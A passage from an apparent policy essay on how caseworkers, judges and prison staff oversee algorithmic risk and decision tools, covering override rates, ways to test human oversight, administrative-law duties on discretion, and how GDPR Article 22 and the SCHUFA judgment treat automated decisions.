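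Independent researchers could make more progress with the ministry's own data. Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit, which officials welcomed but never took up. Eticas then studied the system from outside, with a foundation that works with survivors of domestic violence. Published evaluations of VioGén have been fairly positive, but The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports criticism that the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

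Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending or failing to return from leave. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter risk factors into the software, and the results inform decisions about leave and parole. About 100 of the 750 people who use the system daily are "validators", who decide whether a result fits the data. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official in the justice department says that validators reach the same result as the tool in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more".

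RisCanvi's error rate depends heavily on which ratings count as predicting reoffending. A 2014 report gave the tool a sensitivity of 77 per cent, meaning it had rated that share of reoffenders as medium or high risk. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, counted only high ratings. It found that the full assessment had rated as high risk 28 per cent of the prisoners who reoffended violently and 10 per cent of those who did not. The tool had also changed between the two reports.

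The Catalan government says that RisCanvi succeeds 75 to 80 per cent of the time, according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. If that means that 20 to 25 per cent of results are wrong, validators who change 5 per cent of results leave at least 15 to 20 per cent wrong. But a single success rate can mislead. Dribia found that the short screening version gave a high rating to none of the prisoners who went on to break the terms of their sentence. Because only about 0.5 per cent of prisoners did so, the screening was still right for about 96 per cent of prisoners. A validator who agreed with every result would have had the same success rate without identifying anyone who broke the terms.

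Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle RisCanvi's suggestions. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of its main creators, responds that the tool reduces the department's errors in releasing prisoners. He may well be right, but that doesn't show what the staff who validate its results contribute. The department would have to publish how many wrong results they correct.

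Officials in some other systems depart from their tools' results more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that bail judges in one American city overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. In Canada's prisons, the final security level differs from the Custody Rating Scale's result in 25 per cent of cases, according to a statement on openparliament.ca. Staff placed 16 per cent of Black prisoners at a lower level than the scale indicated and 9 per cent at a higher one.

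| Tool and setting | Date | Override rate | Is the error rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling in Polish job centres | System introduced in 2014 | 0.58% | Not given with the rate |
| GeoMatch, Swiss refugee placement | 2020–2023 | 3.5% | No, because no canton was the single right answer |
| VioGén, Spanish police | 2014 study; officials repeated the figure in 2024 | About 5% | No, only rates of repeat harm at some levels |
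| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Official's estimate, eleven years after launch | 5% or less | Partly, for each type of risk |
| Bail tool, US city | 2016–2020 | 18% | Partly, because researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done |
| Custody Rating Scale, Canadian prisons | Undated | 25% | Not given with the rate |

Canadian prison staff may exercise more judgement than Spanish police officers, or they may just have a worse tool, so it would be a mistake to rank these offices by the independence of their staff.

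### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks that requiring human oversight has made it easier for governments to adopt bad tools. When people object that an algorithm makes mistakes, treats some groups unfairly or ignores individual circumstances, the agency answers that an official reviews every output. But most research suggests that officials are poor at this. Police in London, for example, believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Other studies found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The original objections therefore still apply, but the agency no longer feels it has to answer them.

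He is just as critical of calls for frequent overrides. If an agency trusts a tool so little that it wants staff to overturn many of its outputs, he argues, it should improve the tool or stop using it. If the tool ignores something important, the agency should add it to the tool.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

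Green's argument is strong against an agency that answers every criticism of its tool by pointing to the official who signs. It is less convincing against human oversight in general. Green asks whether officials can reliably correct a tool, but an agency also needs to know whether officials decide better with the tool than without it. In the Colorado trial, children seem to have benefited from the score although teams did not simply follow it. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny overrode many of the tool's errors.

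Green's advice to add whatever the tool leaves out works only for facts that come up regularly. An agency can add a box for medical certificates, but not for every reason somebody might miss an appointment. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethics and context, so the caseworker is still needed in those decisions, even if she is a poor judge of the tool's accuracy.

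Green also says it is an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then wait for public review and approval. To produce that evidence, the agency would have to test its own staff.

### Tests that also work as safeguards

An agency can ask caseworkers to record their own view before they see the tool's output. Comparing that view with their final decision shows how often the output changes their minds, and in which direction. Recording a view first also makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking about the case. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions.

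*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used the same sequence with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants, who included professionals from the Catalan justice system, predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison within two years, and could revise the prediction after seeing the tool's estimate. They tended to move towards the estimate and became slightly more accurate. In focus groups, professionals rejected full automation but saw the tool as useful for training and for checking difficult cases.

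The experiment shows that people can commit to an answer first and still benefit from advice. But it compared people with and without the tool, so it doesn't show whether answering first is better than seeing the estimate straight away. No prisoner's release depended on the answers, and one of the researchers, Andrés Pueyo, helped create RisCanvi.

If recording a first view before seeing the tool's recommendation takes one minute, a caseworker with 60 cases a day spends an hour on it. An agency that requires this in only a random tenth of cases cuts the time to six minutes a day per caseworker and still gets a usable measurement, but the other cases lack the protection of a recorded first view. The agency should keep first views out of staff appraisals, or caseworkers will learn to guess what the tool is about to recommend.

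An agency can measure how many mistakes caseworkers catch by attaching outputs it knows are wrong to closed files and mixing those files with the day's work. It has to make sure that no decision on a test file reaches a real claimant. It also has to include files with correct outputs, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Allegheny's software fault accidentally created a test of this kind.

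Testing caseworkers with planted errors takes a fair number of files. If they catch 15 of 50 errors, the catch rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 50 wrong outputs and 50 right ones takes about 33 hours of staff time. The errors should also be rare on any one day, since caseworkers who find a mistake every hour will be more alert than usual.

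Making a recommendation as easy to reject as to accept removes one of the penalties for rejecting it. With the Home Office's IPIC tool, officials have to write a reason only when they reject a recommendation. If an official with 60 recommendations a day had to write a two-minute reason for every decision, she would need two hours. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random quarter of her decisions, after she has made them. That would take her half an hour, and she would save no time by agreeing with the tool.

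The evidence on equal effort is indirect. High scores changed decisions more in Allegheny, where departing from them required approval, than in the Colorado county, where it did not. An agency could test equal effort directly by introducing it for a random half of its caseworkers. If overrides rose in that half, caseworkers had probably been agreeing with some scores to save time. The planted cases would then show whether the extra overrides were justified.

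An agency can also show every lawful option on the screen, including those the tool does not recommend, which adds a few seconds of a caseworker's time per case. If the agency does this for a random half of its cases and caseworkers choose a previously hidden option in 12 per cent of that half, hiding those options would have determined the outcome in those cases. Where there is one right answer, as in the photograph experiments, the longer list may reduce accuracy somewhat.

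The most expensive of these tests is a blind second decision, in which a colleague decides the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. If these colleagues depart from the tool's recommendation in 20 per cent of cases, and the signed decisions depart from it in 5 per cent, then seeing the output has increased agreement by 15 percentage points. Comparing these overall rates is better than looking for differences case by case, because two caseworkers will sometimes disagree even without a tool.

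At half an hour per case, 200 blind decisions take 100 hours. The comparison measures how much the tool influences decisions, but not whether that influence is good. To judge that, senior staff would have to review the cases where the two decisions differ, without knowing which caseworker had seen the output. An agency with less money can withhold the output from caseworkers in a random sample of live cases, as the Colorado trial did. This requires no duplicate work, although people in that sample lose whatever benefit the tool provides.

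### When overriding makes decisions worse

Caseworkers could think for themselves, and so pass all these tests, but still decide badly. Angelova and colleagues found this among most of the bail judges they studied. In the US city they examined, a report scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for a new arrest led to a recommendation to detain. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

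A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, which is not a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Judge j's effect on accuracy is then:

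ΔM = M(judge j) − M(tool at judge j's release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who later commit misconduct. A positive result means the judge did worse than the tool.

The second term is hard to measure because the tool would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. But cases went to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases give a good idea of how that whole group would behave. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to estimate the result if everyone below the score had been released.

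On average, overriding the tool increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent, who did better, were similar to their colleagues in experience and politics but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant who had been released before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime.

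This is good evidence that authority to depart does not by itself improve decisions. The study is little help to an agency that wants to give discretion only to its most skilled staff, because with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate the share of skilled judges but could not reliably identify them. Many caseworkers decide enough cases to allow a similar calculation, but agencies seldom learn how those cases turned out.

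The judges also had less information than a caseworker ideally would. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. A caseworker who has interviewed a claimant and read the whole file may have much more information that the tool lacks, but one who has six minutes per case is in much the same position as the judges.

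The biggest difference is in the legal aims of the decision. Bail judges in this city had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and could not legally pursue any other aim. Angelova and colleagues could therefore tell whether a decision served its legal purpose. They note that in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims, a tool often covers only some of them, which makes the comparison much harder. Most discretionary casework is closer to sentencing than to bail. A caseworker may waive a sanction because the claimant's child is in hospital, without predicting that he will keep his next appointment. He may well miss that one too, and anyone who scored her override by later attendance would then count it as a mistake.

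## What administrative law requires of the person who decides

Administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, is mostly concerned with how a caseworker reaches her decision. She makes no legal mistake by waiving a sanction because a claimant's child is in hospital, even if the claimant misses the next appointment too. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023), a study of Canadian law, describes this as a duty to exercise discretion in a particular manner, without any guarantee of a particular outcome. The claimant is entitled to have the caseworker consider giving him a warning, even if she decides against it.

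The caseworker must consider the claimant's individual case, weigh what is relevant, make the decision herself and, often, give reasons for it. Courts developed these duties for officials who worked on paper, and each duty covers only some of the ways a tool can narrow her options. In the missed-appointment example, suppose the file contains a hospital letter and the tool displays only the two harshest of the five lawful responses, halving the payment or suspending it.

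### Listening to the individual case

The leading English case on fettering concerned grants for gas cylinders. A 1966 Act allowed a British ministry to give grants to firms that bought new industrial plant, but the ministry had a rule against paying grants on items under £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on cylinders that cost about £20 each. It argued that a minister with a discretion could not bind himself by such a rule.

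In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an authority may apply a precise policy if it is, in Lord Reid's words, "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". He saw no great difference between a policy and a rule, and said an authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a precise policy. The authority doesn't have to hold an oral hearing, but it must not refuse to listen at all.

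A benefits agency may therefore have a policy that a missed appointment normally halves the payment. The policy becomes a fetter if the caseworker has no way to act on the hospital letter. With the two-option screen, she can read the letter and believe it, but her mildest option is still to halve the payment. McCann finds that the common question in Canadian cases about closed minds is whether a person's submissions would be futile. In this case they would be. The agency would have a better defence if she could pass the case to a colleague who can enter a warning, as long as staff know about this route and have time to use it.

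*British Oxygen* is of limited use to claimants because it protects people who speak up. The company had lawyers and had exchanged letters with the ministry for over a year, but a claimant who has never heard that a warning is possible is unlikely to ask for one. Lord Reid also found almost nothing in the 1966 Act to guide the minister's choice. An agency will find it harder to defend a fixed tariff, even one with exceptions, if the statute tells officials to look at the person's circumstances.

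Under Danish law, when a statute requires an individual assessment, an authority may not replace it with a fixed rule. Danish lawyers call doing so placing discretion "under a rule" (*skøn under regel*). An agency may use guidelines, but if it always applies a cut of half, a claimant could challenge that cut even without having asked for an exception.

German courts treat a complete failure to use discretion as an error in its own right, called *Ermessensnichtgebrauch* (non-use of discretion). An official makes this error if she thinks she must cut the payment when the statute only permits it, even if a careful official might have chosen the same cut. The two-option screen can lead to this error, because a caseworker who joined after the milder responses disappeared may believe that the law requires a cut.

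### Weighing what is relevant

Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argues that English public law is flexible enough to deal with many of the problems predictive tools create. One rule she uses is that officials must consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. In *Venables*, for example, the Home Secretary acted unlawfully by considering newspaper campaigns when he decided how long two boys who had committed murder should stay in custody.

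The hospital letter is plainly relevant to the missed appointment. If the caseworker accepts the cut without considering the letter, her decision is flawed even if all five responses were on the screen. Her decision is also flawed if the tool labels the absence "unexcused" because the file has no medical certificate, and she treats the label as conclusive.

A factor that improves a prediction may still be legally irrelevant to a decision. Oswald quotes the statistician Richard Berk, who wrote that if shoe size helped to predict reoffending, it could go into the model, and the reason it helped would not matter. Suppose a tool predicts that a claimant will miss his next appointment partly because of his postcode, in a district with few buses. The prediction might justify offering him a later appointment, but it is a poor reason to halve his benefit. However, Oswald expects courts to be reluctant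 to reject an unbiased predictor that has an explainable link to the programme's purpose. If so, the rule against considering irrelevant factors would exclude shoe size but perhaps few other predictors.

Oswald also considers the opposite possibility, that if tools prove accurate, courts may start to treat their outputs as relevant information that officials ought to obtain. A caseworker could then be at fault for ignoring a score. Among her cautions is that a model trained on adult men may be of little relevance to women or teenagers. The missed-appointment case calls for further caution, because a forecast of attendance doesn't establish what response would be fair.

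Removing options also makes some relevant facts useless. If the caseworker cannot cut the claimant's benefit by a quarter, even a thorough investigation of whether he could still pay his rent after such a cut would not affect her decision.

### Making the decision oneself

An official given a power by law may not delegate it without authority. English courts allow a large exception, named after the *Carltona* case of 1943, that lets civil servants decide in a minister's name. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, is pessimistic about whether the rule against delegation could control algorithmic tools. The courts look at who took the final decision, so the rule hardly affects a tool that advises an official.

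Two of the cases he discusses show the limits. In *Lavender*, a housing minister had a policy of refusing permission for mineral working if the agriculture minister objected. This was unlawful because the objection alone had come to decide the outcome. In *New College London*, the Supreme Court considered the confirmations that foreign students need from their colleges to get a visa. The court accepted the arrangement because immigration officials kept "the last word" and the confirmation was strong but not conclusive evidence.

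A caseworker can safely treat the tool's recommendation as strong evidence, even if she rarely disagrees with it, but if she treats it as final, she is in the same position as the housing minister. The judges in *New College London* pointed out that officials had refused a significant number of students who had a confirmation, so an agency's override rate may have some value in court, even though it is a weak measure of independent judgement.

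Butler mainly objects that the most important choices often come before the final decision. Suppose a contractor's programmer removes the warning and the smaller cut from the screen to simplify it. The change affects every claimant who misses an appointment, but a court that looks only at who made the final decision will find a caseworker. There is also serious doubt that *Carltona* allows an agency to delegate decisions to a private contractor, so agencies have a reason to get an official to sign whatever the contractor's software produces.

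Butler sees a possible remedy in *Noon v Matthews*, a case about the prosecution of unlawful punt operators by a river authority, the Conservators of the River Cam. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the general policy on prosecutions themselves, but could let their river manager decide whether to prosecute in a particular case. By analogy, a senior official responsible for sanctions would have to approve the menu and the scoring rules, and others could then apply them. This is practical because it does not require one person to review thousands of sanctions.

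Butler doubts that the courts will take this approach on their own. Higher courts have usually asked whether a power as a whole can be delegated, without considering its parts separately, and have given little weight to how serious the consequences are. Lord Sales, a senior British judge, has however suggested outside court that the rules on delegating to people may not apply to automated systems.

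### Giving the real reasons

English judges have avoided creating a general duty to give reasons, but they require reasons in many cases, especially where important rights are at stake. According to Oswald, the reasons must then leave no genuine doubt about what the official decided and why. In *Doody*, a case about how long life prisoners should serve, the House of Lords wanted the Home Secretary to reveal "how his mind is working". In a later case, Lord Carnwath said that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure behind the decision. An agency therefore can't excuse inadequate reasons because software prepared the case.

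Suppose the claimant receives a letter saying that the agency has halved his payment because he missed an appointment without a valid reason. This may explain why the agency sanctioned him, but not the size of the sanction. The real reason for the size is that the caseworker's screen showed no smaller sanction. If generative AI adds a paragraph on why a warning would have been inadequate, the letter will look more complete but be less truthful, because nobody considered a warning.

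Oswald suggests that an official's reasons should identify any disagreement with the tool and, if the official followed it anyway, explain why. She also thinks a person should hear the gist of the case against them before the decision, including the main factors behind a risk score. Publishing the whole model would not achieve this. A tool that police in Durham used to assess offenders had more than 4.2 million decision points, and a claimant would learn more from being told that his file lacks a medical certificate.

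Oswald thinks the amount of detail needed depends on how urgent and serious the decision is. A police officer responding to possible domestic violence may have to act on a risk rating alone, while a parole board has time for a full explanation. A benefit sanction can usually wait a day or two and may cause someone to lose their home, so the caseworker needs a level of detail closer to the parole board's.

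Canada's Federal Court has considered such questions in cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that visa officers use to view applicants' details and prepare notes on refusals. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The judge found that a visa officer had made it. He also held that the court had to decide if the refusal was reasonable on the record, whether or not the officer had used artificial intelligence.

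This is sensible up to a point, since an officer can use a spreadsheet and still reach a well-founded refusal. But the tool helps determine part of what is in the record. If an officer never saw a bank statement because the spreadsheet had no column for it, and then chose a standard sentence about insufficient funds, the applicant would have to find the omission himself. McCann had already criticised Canada's Supreme Court for overlooking this problem. In its 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, the Court told judges to look for an official's expertise in her reasons, but did not consider how software may compress and change the information before she sees it.

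### Does a decision need a mental process?

Australian judges have disagreed about whether an official can decide a question without thinking about it. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official in Hobart entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter contained the sentence "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich paid it on time.

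The official had not read the letter before it went out, and could not explain how the reference to interest had got into it. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much interest. In 2016 the tax office made a formal decision on the request and cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the tax office had already used its power in his favour and could not use it again.

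In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter to Pintarich, read naturally, meant that paying a lump sum would settle his whole debt. He still lost by two votes to one. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, explains that the majority found no decision had been made because nobody had gone through a mental process to reach a conclusion.

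Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision generally involves a mental process, but noted that people can decide without explicit thought, or make a different decision from the one they intended. Nothing had warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. Kerr also doubted that the majority's test could work in every case, since automated systems now make complex decisions without any human thought. The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success.

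The majority's test may be less useful against nominal decisions than it first appears. If a caseworker presses "accept" without reading anything, the claimant could argue that nobody has decided to cut his payment. But a court might well answer that choosing to accept a recommendation is a mental process, even if a brief one. The caseworker means to impose the cut, whereas the official in Hobart had not meant to decide about the interest at all.

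The test could also hurt claimants. Courts often review only decisions, so an agency might argue that there was no decision to review. A claimant whose letter says the agency will take no action may later learn that nobody had considered his case and that the agency is free to sanction him. Pintarich lost because of the tax official's own account of what the official had not thought about. Kerr's approach would let people rely on the letters they receive.

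### Keeping discretion away from full automation

German legislators avoided part of this difficulty by restricting which decisions an authority may automate. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) describes the rule in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the official has no discretion in interpreting the conditions or in choosing what follows from them. A sanction with five possible outcomes would clearly fail this general test, although Germany has separate procedural codes for taxes and social benefits.

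The section has two large gaps. It applies only to full automation, so it does not cover an agency whose employee merely approves the system's output. A claimant in that case has to rely on the rule against failing to exercise discretion. The legislature can also remove the obstacle to full automation by abolishing the discretion, as the Dutch legislature did for speeding fines.

In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a different approach in disputes over an algorithm that had assigned schoolteachers to posts, some of them far from home. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. But it required that a person in the process be able to check the output and validate or refute it. The people affected must also be able to know how the algorithm works, and the algorithm must not discriminate.

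The Italian requirement applies to decision support as well as full automation. With the two-option screen, the caseworker can validate the 50 percent cut but can reject it only by choosing something worse, so she cannot really refute it. The requirement is less effective against a tool that shows every option to staff who have no time to use them. Those caseworkers are legally able to refute the output, and an agency could cite that ability without showing that anyone uses it.

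*Artificial intelligence and administrative discretion* finds that the legal frameworks of the EU, the United States and Spain do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and argues that AI can be suitable where the discretion involves correlations. It proposes adapting the duties of care and reason-giving, and judicial review, according to how the decision affects the person concerned. *Public Administration Algorithm Decision-Making and the Rule of Law* (2021) argues that an authority needs a statutory power before it can issue a valid automated decision. This requirement would at least make legislators discuss which decisions they want to automate, but it would do little about systems in which a caseworker makes the final selection from a menu.

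### Can an algorithm have discretion?

McCann gives a reason for keeping people in these decisions that doesn't depend on how accurate the tool is. He argues that discretion in public law is a power that comes with duties, not just the ability to produce different answers, and that the official has to form her own opinion from the facts of the particular case. An algorithm sorts cases by boundaries that somebody set beforehand. Neither following fixed instructions nor adding a random element counts as exercising discretion, because the first is equivalent to an official fettering her discretion and the second makes the variation arbitrary.

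On this view, the algorithm can't hold discretion, but it can fetter the people who do, including the managers who choose the tool, the engineers who design it, the staff who enter the data and the official who interprets the result. McCann doesn't object to automating a decision that requires no judgment. In Vancouver, an owner who provides the required information and payment gets a dog licence. But someone has to judge whether a dog has "a known propensity" to attack without provocation and so must wear a muzzle.

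McCann also accepts tools that advise. In his example, an animal charity with a statutory power to rehome abandoned dogs uses an algorithm to recommend which applicants to approve. An employee looks at the points the algorithm has highlighted and reads the rest of the form for anything that suggests a different answer. She finds nothing and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks she has exercised her discretion. The example is rather favourable to his view, because she has time to read the whole form and can choose any outcome.

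McCann is stricter about requiring officials to use a tool. Canadian courts have limited how far tribunals may press their members to decide alike. A tribunal may hold meetings to discuss a difficult case, but a superior may not impose these meetings, nobody may take attendance, and the members who heard the case must decide it. McCann infers that an agency should not make a tool mandatory unless the legislature has told it to, and should not set targets that staff can meet only by relying on the tool. Logging which officials reject recommendations is a little like taking attendance. But tribunal members need an independence from their superiors that caseworkers don't usually have, so a court might allow a benefits agency more control.

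The claim that everything is settled in advance may be the weakest part of the argument. It fits a scoring model better than generative AI, which can change its recommendation in response to a hospital letter that no designer foresaw. McCann would probably reply that discretion also requires someone who is committed to the decision and can feel what is at stake. That is a serious moral argument, but it is hard to turn into a legal test, because it is much easier for a court to find out whether the caseworker opened the letter than whether she felt committed to the result.

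### Guidelines and missing menu entries

An agency can point out in reply that guidelines also narrow discretion and are welcome in law. Guidelines help officials use their powers consistently, which makes arbitrary differences less likely, and published ones let people predict how an agency will treat them. McCann acknowledges that treating like cases alike is a legitimate aim in Canadian law. By this argument, an agency that may instruct its caseworkers to cut payments by half in ordinary cases may also display that instruction on their screens.

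The agency is right about ordinary cases, but a written guideline and a menu work differently in exceptional ones. Suppose the guideline recommends a cut of half "unless there are special circumstances". The caseworker with the hospital letter can read that phrase and depart from the guideline, the claimant's adviser can quote it, and a judge can ask why the official did not apply it. If the agency instead deletes the warning from a menu, the caseworker may not notice that it is missing. She and the adviser have no text to interpret or quote, and the file does not show the judge that a warning was ever possible.

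Software does not have to have this effect, and written guidelines can be just as rigid in practice if supervisors punish staff who depart from them. Kela left smaller cuts out of its written instructions, which could have hidden that option from new staff as effectively as a menu. An agency could also use software to support the law against fettering discretion, by displaying all five responses with the usual one marked and a field for special circumstances. The legal question is then whether the official can listen to something new and act on it, as it was for the ministry's £25 rule.

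### When a screen works as an unpublished rule

Under American law, people can also challenge a missing option by questioning how the agency adopted the screen. Agencies must consult the public on new rules, except those about their own organisation and procedure, but Talbert argues that a mandatory screen can fall outside that exemption. When judges decide whether an agency has made a binding rule, they look at whether its action constrains officials in practice across many cases, as a setting that nobody can override does.

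Agencies' two main answers are that they may develop policy case by case without a formal rule, and that a tool is a way of organising work. Talbert replies to the first that a software setting applies before the official opens any file, and that nothing in the file can change it. To the second, he replies that ordering tasks is procedure, but removing a lawful line of reasoning affects the substance. He considers ICE's removal of the release recommendation a stronger example than the change to the disability tool eCAT, because ICE removed an outcome, while the eCAT change removed only one way of reaching an outcome.

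Whether the ICE change was binding is disputable, because the tool still only made a recommendation and the answer depends on how officers and their supervisors responded to it. The two-option sanctions screen would be an easier case. An American agency would probably have to consult the public before announcing that caseworkers could no longer issue warnings that the law allows. There seems to be no good reason to exempt it from that duty when it removes the warning option from a menu instead.

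Talbert limits his argument to mandatory tools, and even for these he would consider formal consultation only when a change substantially alters the available lines of reasoning or the pattern of outcomes. He also asks agencies to disclose which answers block which later steps, the order officials must follow, and which parts of the tool shape the official record, but he does not ask for the source code. A benefits agency could meet much of this demand with a single page that lists the responses the law allows next to those on the caseworker's screen, with the date of each change.

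## When data protection and AI law treat a decision as automated

Even if an agency publishes its menu of responses, its caseworkers may still sign whatever the tool recommends. Judges in administrative law cases mostly looked for a person who took the final decision, and they often accepted a signature as enough. Claimants in Europe can also use data protection law, under which a decision that a person signed can still count as automated if it relied heavily enough on a computer's output.

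The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version after Brexit and rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that build AI tools and the agencies that use them, but those that matter most for casework do not apply yet.

### Article 22 and the value of a signature

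Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A benefit cut has such an effect. The processing may include profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or behaviour. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a ban, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains.

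The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. The first two seldom help a public authority. Claimants do not sign a contract for social assistance, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent freely. An agency will therefore usually need an authorising law. That law must include safeguards that at least let people give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data.

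An agency avoids these requirements if its decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing, so it has a strong incentive to add a person at the end of the process. Suppose it makes 100,000 automated decisions a year. Persuading parliament to authorise them could take years, and the agency would then have to give every claimant a human review on request. If staff instead spent one minute on each case and pressed "accept", the work would take 1,667 hours a year, or about one full-time job.

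The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in joint guidance in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and it left open whether Article 22 applies when someone with that authority nearly always follows the score.

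### When a score is the decision

The CJEU took up that question in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to someone known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the loan decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA had calculated its score automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases, so the score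 had a significant effect on the applicant.

Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (in the English wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons) to establish, carry out or end a contract. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

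After this judgment, scoring can fall under Article 22 even when a bank employee makes the final decision, because the score is complete before she sees it. Whether it does depends on how heavily she relies on the score. The result in this case rested on a factual finding that low scores led to refusals in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Courts will need similar evidence about other tools, and the judgment does not set a threshold.

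An average acceptance rate would be poor evidence of whether caseworkers decide independently. Suppose they accept 99 per cent of recommendations to cut a payment but only half of the recommendations to take no action. If the tool makes both recommendations equally often, the average is about 75 per cent, which would make caseworkers seem fairly independent. But when the tool recommends a cut, its recommendation almost always determines the outcome. SCHUFA's low scores had this effect, regardless of how banks treated high scores.

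To tell reliance from mere agreement, a court would also need some blind decisions for comparison.

### Tools that decide which cases a person sees

A bank employee saw OQ's application, but other tools determine whether anyone looks at a case. Binns and Veale (2021) analysed such arrangements in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on how Article 22 applies to multi-stage decisions.

Suppose a tool refuses 100 of 1,000 applications as plainly ineligible and passes the other 900 to caseworkers, who read them carefully. The agency can truthfully say that people decide 90 per cent of its cases, but no person decided the 100 refusals. Binns and Veale warn that adequate human involvement overall can hide the fact that some people receive fully automated decisions. Whether a decision is automated should be judged for each applicant, since Article 22 protects individuals.

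The law is harder to apply if the tool approves 900 applications automatically and sends 100 to caseworkers. A court could call the automatic approvals insignificant because the 900 applicants got what they wanted, or significant because the tool might have withheld approval. Caseworkers will decide the other 100 applications, but those applicants face delay and questions that the 900 avoid. The British model that selects Universal Credit claims for review raises the same issue. Selection probably does not affect a claimant significantly if the review is a short form, but it might if the review brings months of demands for bank statements.

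Binns and Veale also point out that an early automated stage can rule out some outcomes before a person makes a choice at a later stage. They expected courts to struggle to develop clear and consistent rules for all these arrangements. Two years later, the SCHUFA judgment established that the decision can occur at an early stage. But a low SCHUFA score nearly settled the final outcome, so the case offers less guidance on a tool that rules out two of five possible outcomes.

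### When one authority scores and decides

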